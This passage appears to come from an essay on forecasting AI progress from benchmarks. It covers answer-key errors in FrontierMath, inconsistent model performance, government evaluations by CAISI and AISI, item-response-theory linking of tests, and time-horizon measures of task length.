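In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, Epoch AI had earlier tried to estimate how much of the benchmark existing models could solve with repeated attempts. Over 32 runs of GPT-5, the share of problems solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. All available runs of all models had together solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that this total would level off below 70%. But if a third of the problems had fatal errors, repeated attempts could not have taken any model much above two thirds. The apparent ceiling may have come largely from errors in the answer key, much as wrong transcripts had limited scores on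 Switchboard.

The review may have missed some errors. According to henry, Epoch used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find suspect problems, which mathematicians then checked. Models are most likely to flag a problem when their answer differs from the official one, so errors could remain where the models gave the same wrong answer.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and lets it keep notes. ARC Prize reports a score of 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's announcement reports 99.9%, obtained with a different setup. Mixing the two scores in one series would distort it as badly as mixing operating points does in face recognition.

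The computing budget also matters, as it did in DARPA's 1998 broadcast news test. First Proof (2026), a project in which expert reviewers grade AI-written proofs, gave several systems ten research problems in October 2026. Astra alone answered seven correctly for $36, while ProofCouncil, an academic team's system built around Astra, answered nine for $1,888.

A model that can solve a problem may not solve it every time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 original private problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems in total.

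*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this inconsistency on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. It tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 86%, so the failure rate rose from 2–4% to about 14%. With four tries, all five could succeed on every family, so most of these failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

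Kelly and colleagues started from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so these rates do not describe easy questions in general. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual questions than on text.

NIST's face searches had a similar gap between results with and without a strict threshold, and errors fell more slowly at strict thresholds, so forecasters have reason to estimate progress in reliability separately. Humanity's First Exam has had only one round, so it cannot yet provide a rate of progress.

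### What government evaluators publish

NIST now has a unit for testing general-purpose models. The government re-established its AI Safety Institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The unit's current name is the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the unit as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems.

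In May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI estimated that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. The table gives six of the nine test results and the combined rating.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |
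| Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Advanced science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Mathematics contest | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Combined rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model appeared to lag by only about two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible as a general comparison because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not easily have trained on. CAISI also ran DeepSeek's model on rented computers and reproduced one of the company's published scores to rule out a faulty setup.

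CAISI has a stake in the subject, though. A presentation by NIST (2026) lists tracking competition between the United States and China among CAISI's areas of focus, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. NIST's older face and speaker tests were not meant to track that competition, so a forecaster should compare CAISI's estimates with those of other groups.

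Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes trends in absolute ability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says models now succeed more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The odds of success rose at least twelvefold. In 2023, models could do cybersecurity tasks suited to people with less than a year of experience, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years. AISI's charts show the best result so far, so their lines cannot fall even if a new model does worse.

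The new evaluations differ from NIST's older ones in ways that matter for building a series:

| | NIST's face searches | CAISI's 2026 comparison | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy | Developers never see the photographs | Two of nine tests held out | Two problems public; OpenAI had 28 of the original 48 private ones |
| Fixed task | NIST repeated the 2013 test exactly in 2018 | A statistical model combines 16 tests | Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems |
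| Older systems | Scores from 2013 and 2018 directly comparable | 35 models on one scale | Epoch reran selected recent models |

Current models are better suited to a long series of evaluations in one respect. Researchers can keep an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and run it unchanged on new tests many years from now, even if its developer stops offering it.

It is unclear how long CAISI's own series will continue. Its later report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, includes the same kind of chart of American and Chinese models over time. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of plans to move three of CAISI's senior officials. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) then said CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. CAISI still issues guidance. On 24 November,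 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft for public comment.

### Joining short tests into a long series

Because individual tests saturate so quickly, CAISI links them with a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is

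probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

CAISI then converts ability into a rating, on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving any given task.

Suppose an old model solves 50% of test A and 10% of a harder test B, and a new model solves 50% of test B. On test B, the new model's odds of success are 1 to 1 and the old model's are 1 to 9. This ninefold difference puts the new model about 400 points ahead. If all the tasks within each test are equally hard, the new model should solve 90% of test A, even if nobody has run it on that test. The old model connects the two tests in the same way a frozen system does.

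This scale allows a rough check of whether the old rates apply. CAISI says DeepSeek V4 Pro, rated 800, performs similarly to GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier. If GPT-5 is also rated about 800, the rise to GPT-5.5's 1260 took eight or nine months, so the odds of solving a given task tripled every three and a half to four months. In NIST's repeated face search test, the odds of ranking the right person first took about 21 months to triple.

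The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, because CAISI's odds are for an individual task and NIST's are averages over easy and hard searches. It also uses only two American models. But the gap is so large that forecasters should not use the old face recognition rate as a default for general-purpose models.

The same calculation shows that a test can saturate quickly even if progress in the technology does not accelerate. If all the tasks on a test are equally hard, raising the score from 5% to 95% requires the odds of success to rise 361-fold. At the pace implied by CAISI's figures, that would take 19 to 21 months. A test with a wider range of difficulty would take longer to saturate.

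Linking assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every task, but CAISI's results conflict with this. Claude Opus 4.6 is rated 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so under that assumption it should do better on every test. DeepSeek scored higher on four of the nine, including all three mathematics contests. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Still, the overall rating depends on how much weight each field gets, and CAISI's equal weighting of five fields is not the only reasonable choice.

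The method also assumes that the official answers are correct and that test conditions stay constant. A task with a wrong official answer looks extremely difficult because even the best models fail it. Changes in budgets or harnesses can look like changes in ability, so CAISI controls both.

Saturated tests make weak links. All four models in CAISI's comparison scored at least 90% on each of the mathematics contests, which therefore could not separate them well. First Proof's harder problems exposed a much larger gap. A system built on Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, solved none of the ten. Ten failures rule out a success rate above about 26% at 95% confidence, whereas Astra alone solved seven. Estimates of the lag vary accordingly:

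| Evidence | Estimated lag |
| --- | --- |
| Tests chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI's general comparison, May 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI, using external data | 4 to 8 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months |
| First Proof's reviewers, October 2026 | About 10 months or more |

These estimates compare different groups of models. DeepSeek and CAISI compared a Chinese model with American ones, while the others compared open-weight models with closed ones. For the last row, the reviewers judged the Kimi system generally less capable than the leading model of December 2025. Forecasters who mention "the lag" should therefore specify which models and what kind of task they mean.

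### Measuring tasks by the time people need

Researchers can also extend a series if they rate each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, an approach associated with the evaluation organisation METR. They time people on tasks of many lengths, run models on the same tasks and fit a curve that relates each model's success rate to human time. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%. When models master the short tasks, researchers can add longer ones without changing the unit.

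Suppose a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon is one hour. The odds of success here are inversely proportional to task length, so the model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less. A forecast of the one-hour horizon alone would be little help in predicting when an employer could leave the model to work unchecked.

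The shape of the curve also affects the estimated rate of progress. AISI's figures for hour-long tasks imply that the odds of success rose at least 12.7-fold. If the odds are inversely proportional to task length, as in the example, the time horizon also grew at least 12.7-fold, but if the odds only halve when tasks become four times as long, it grew at least 160-fold. Telling which is right requires success rates at more than one length.

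Time horizons also depend on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. That may be reasonable within one kind of work, but it fails across kinds. Models solve FrontierMath problems that would take a specialist hours or days, yet sometimes fail questions in Humanity's First Exam that most people find simple. Adding easy visual questions or difficult mathematics to the set of tasks could therefore change a model's horizon even if the model stayed the same.

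Long tasks are expensive to calibrate as well. Timing ten skilled people on a month-long task takes ten months of paid work, and a useful curve needs many such tasks. If models improve quickly, the longest tasks may be too short to measure the best models by the time researchers finish timing people.
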